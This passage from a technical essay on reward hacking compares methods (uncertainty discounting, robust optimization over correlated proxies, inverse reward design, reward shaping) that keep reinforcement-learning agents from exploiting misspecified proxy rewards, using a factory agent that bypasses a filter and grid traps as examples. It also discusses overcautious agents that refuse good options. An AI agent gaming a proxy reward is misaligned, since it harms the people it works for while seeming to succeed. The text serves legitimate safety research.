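$$J(s,a) = \frac{\mu(s,a)}{1 + \sigma_m(s,a) + \sigma_h(s,a)}$$

where $\mu$ is the average of several value estimates, $\sigma_m$ is the disagreement among those estimates, and $\sigma_h$ is the disagreement among human annotators about the reward. More experience usually reduces $\sigma_m$, but $\sigma_h$ can stay large however often the agent takes the action. In the factory, where bypass is worth 20 in total and the filter 10, the agent filters if the annotators' scores for bypass have a standard deviation above 1 and they agree about filtering. If one annotator has seen the river and scores bypass at −8 while two others score it at 2, the standard deviation is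 5.8 and the discounted value of bypass is 2.9. If nobody has looked, the value stays close to 20.

The main test used a 10 by 10 grid with three traps. Each trap gave 4 points of observed reward but counted against the agent in the true reward. In the last 100 episodes, an ordinary learner visited traps 4,290 times, more than half of the available steps, while the discounting agent visited them 274 times. CQL, the offline algorithm that Li and colleagues had also tested, did no better than the ordinary learner, with 4,367 visits. This fits the doubters' argument, because CQL lowers the value of actions missing from the data, and the traps were among the squares that appeared most often in the data.

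But the annotators in this test were simulated. One of them gave scores with a standard deviation of 1.0 on the traps and 0.2 everywhere else, so the experiment effectively marked the traps for the agent. The results show that an agent can use such information, but not that real annotators would provide it.

Estimating uncertainty reduced trap visits only modestly unless the agent also used the estimates in planning. An ordinary learner made 16.2 trap visits per episode, and an agent that estimated both kinds of disagreement but didn't discount for them made 13.5. When the agent did discount for them, visits fell to almost zero.

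The formula also has a weakness when values are negative. An action worth −10 with a total disagreement of 3 gets a score of −2.5, so the agent prefers it to an action worth −5 with no disagreement. The paper's proof that more uncertainty lowers the score assumes a positive value.

### Planning for every reward that correlates with the proxy

Liu, Sun and Zheng (2026), in *Robust Optimization for Mitigating Reward Hacking with Correlated Proxies*, keep doubt alive by assumption. They start with a reference policy, such as the operators' current behaviour. They assume that over the states and actions this policy visits, the true reward has a correlation of $r$ with the proxy. The agent then plans for the worst reward that fits this assumption. If a policy visits only states and actions that the reference policy also visits, its improvement in true reward over the reference policy is at least

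$$r\,\bar p - \sqrt{1-r^2}\,\sqrt{\chi^2 - \bar p^{\,2}}$$

Here $\bar p$ is the gain in average proxy reward, measured in standard deviations of the proxy, and $\chi^2$ measures how far the new policy's choices depart from the reference policy's. The improvement is measured in standard deviations of the true reward. If the reference policy takes an action with probability $q$ and the new policy always takes it, $\chi^2$ is $1/q - 1$. The assumption doesn't limit how bad the reward could be in states the reference policy never visits, so the agent should also avoid those states.

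Suppose the factory's operators bypass at random on 1 percent of days, and daily output, which counts equally in both rewards, varies with a standard deviation of 1 point. The correlation between proxy and true reward is then about 0.68. If the agent switches to bypassing every day, $\chi^2$ is 99, and the formula gives a worst-case loss of 8.9 points a day, which in this example is exactly the true loss. The formula doesn't depend on the number of recorded days, so the agent is just as cautious after a million days as after a thousand.

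The agent doesn't stop the occasional bypassing either, because its best guaranteed policy is to keep bypassing on 1 percent of days, as the operators did. It also wouldn't switch to a beneficial recycling loop that the operators had used just as rarely. And if the operators had bypassed on more than about 13 percent of days, the correlation would be negative, so no positive $r$ would cover the true reward.

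Liu and colleagues tested the method on traffic control, a pandemic, glucose monitoring, a tomato-watering game and a language model. It earned more true reward than the reference policy in all five. An older method, which follows the proxy but penalises departures from the reference policy, did worse than the reference policy in the pandemic. The older method beat the new one in three of the other settings, but the researchers had tuned it using the true reward, which designers wouldn't have in practice.

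### The cost of considering too many rewards

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues note that their robot would avoid a giant pot of gold for the same reason it avoids lava. If the set of plausible rewards is broad enough, every action has a terrible worst case, so the agent has no basis for choosing among them.

The tomato game shows how much the size of the set can matter. The true reward counts watered tomatoes, but the proxy also adds a bonus for standing at a sprinkler. The reference policy got a true reward of 5.96. The robust agent got 8.24 with $r$ set to 0.4. It got only 0.13 at 0.1, which allows for rewards that are barely related to the proxy, and 0.37 at 0.9, where it relied on the proxy too much.

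Worst-case planning over rewards also needs a reference point. If the designers define one action as worth zero under every plausible reward, the agent will choose it over any single alternative that might be worth less than zero, however unlikely that is. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues tried three reference points, and the average behaviour in training worked best. In a plant where average behaviour includes some bypassing, the agent would then judge everything else against a standard that includes bypassing.

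Liu, Summa and colleagues (2026), in *Behavior-Discriminative Reward Shaping for Reward-Robust Reinforcement Learning*, make the set of rewards smaller without giving up any protection by removing differences that can't change which policy is better, such as potential-based bonuses that cancel along a route. This improved results in all eight of their main tasks. They also trained simulated robots on rewards altered so that walking backwards could earn reward, then scored them on the original reward. At the largest alteration, the two-legged walker scored −188 with their method and −260 without it, compared with about 3,400 when trained on the original reward. Hedging around a badly wrong reward reduced the loss slightly, but the robot still failed.

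The table compares the two forms of caution about dynamics with inverse reward design that plans for the worst case. "Tested" means the designer tried the proxy in that situation and accepted the result.

| Dynamics | Proxy there | Worst case over transitions | Novelty penalty | Inverse reward design |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Familiar | Right | Acts well | Acts well | Acts well if tested; otherwise may refuse a good option |
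| Familiar | Wrong | Does the harm | Does the harm | Avoids the harm if untested (lava after 10,000 crossings); does it if tested (bypass), unless audits reveal the error |
| Unfamiliar | Right | Refuses options that might score badly | Refuses good options along with bad ones | Refuses many untested options; if tested, may misjudge where an action leads |
| Unfamiliar | Wrong | Does the harm unless it might also cut the proxy score enough | Avoids the harm unless the proxy pays more than the penalty | Avoids the harm if untested and foreseen; if tested, has no reason to avoid it |
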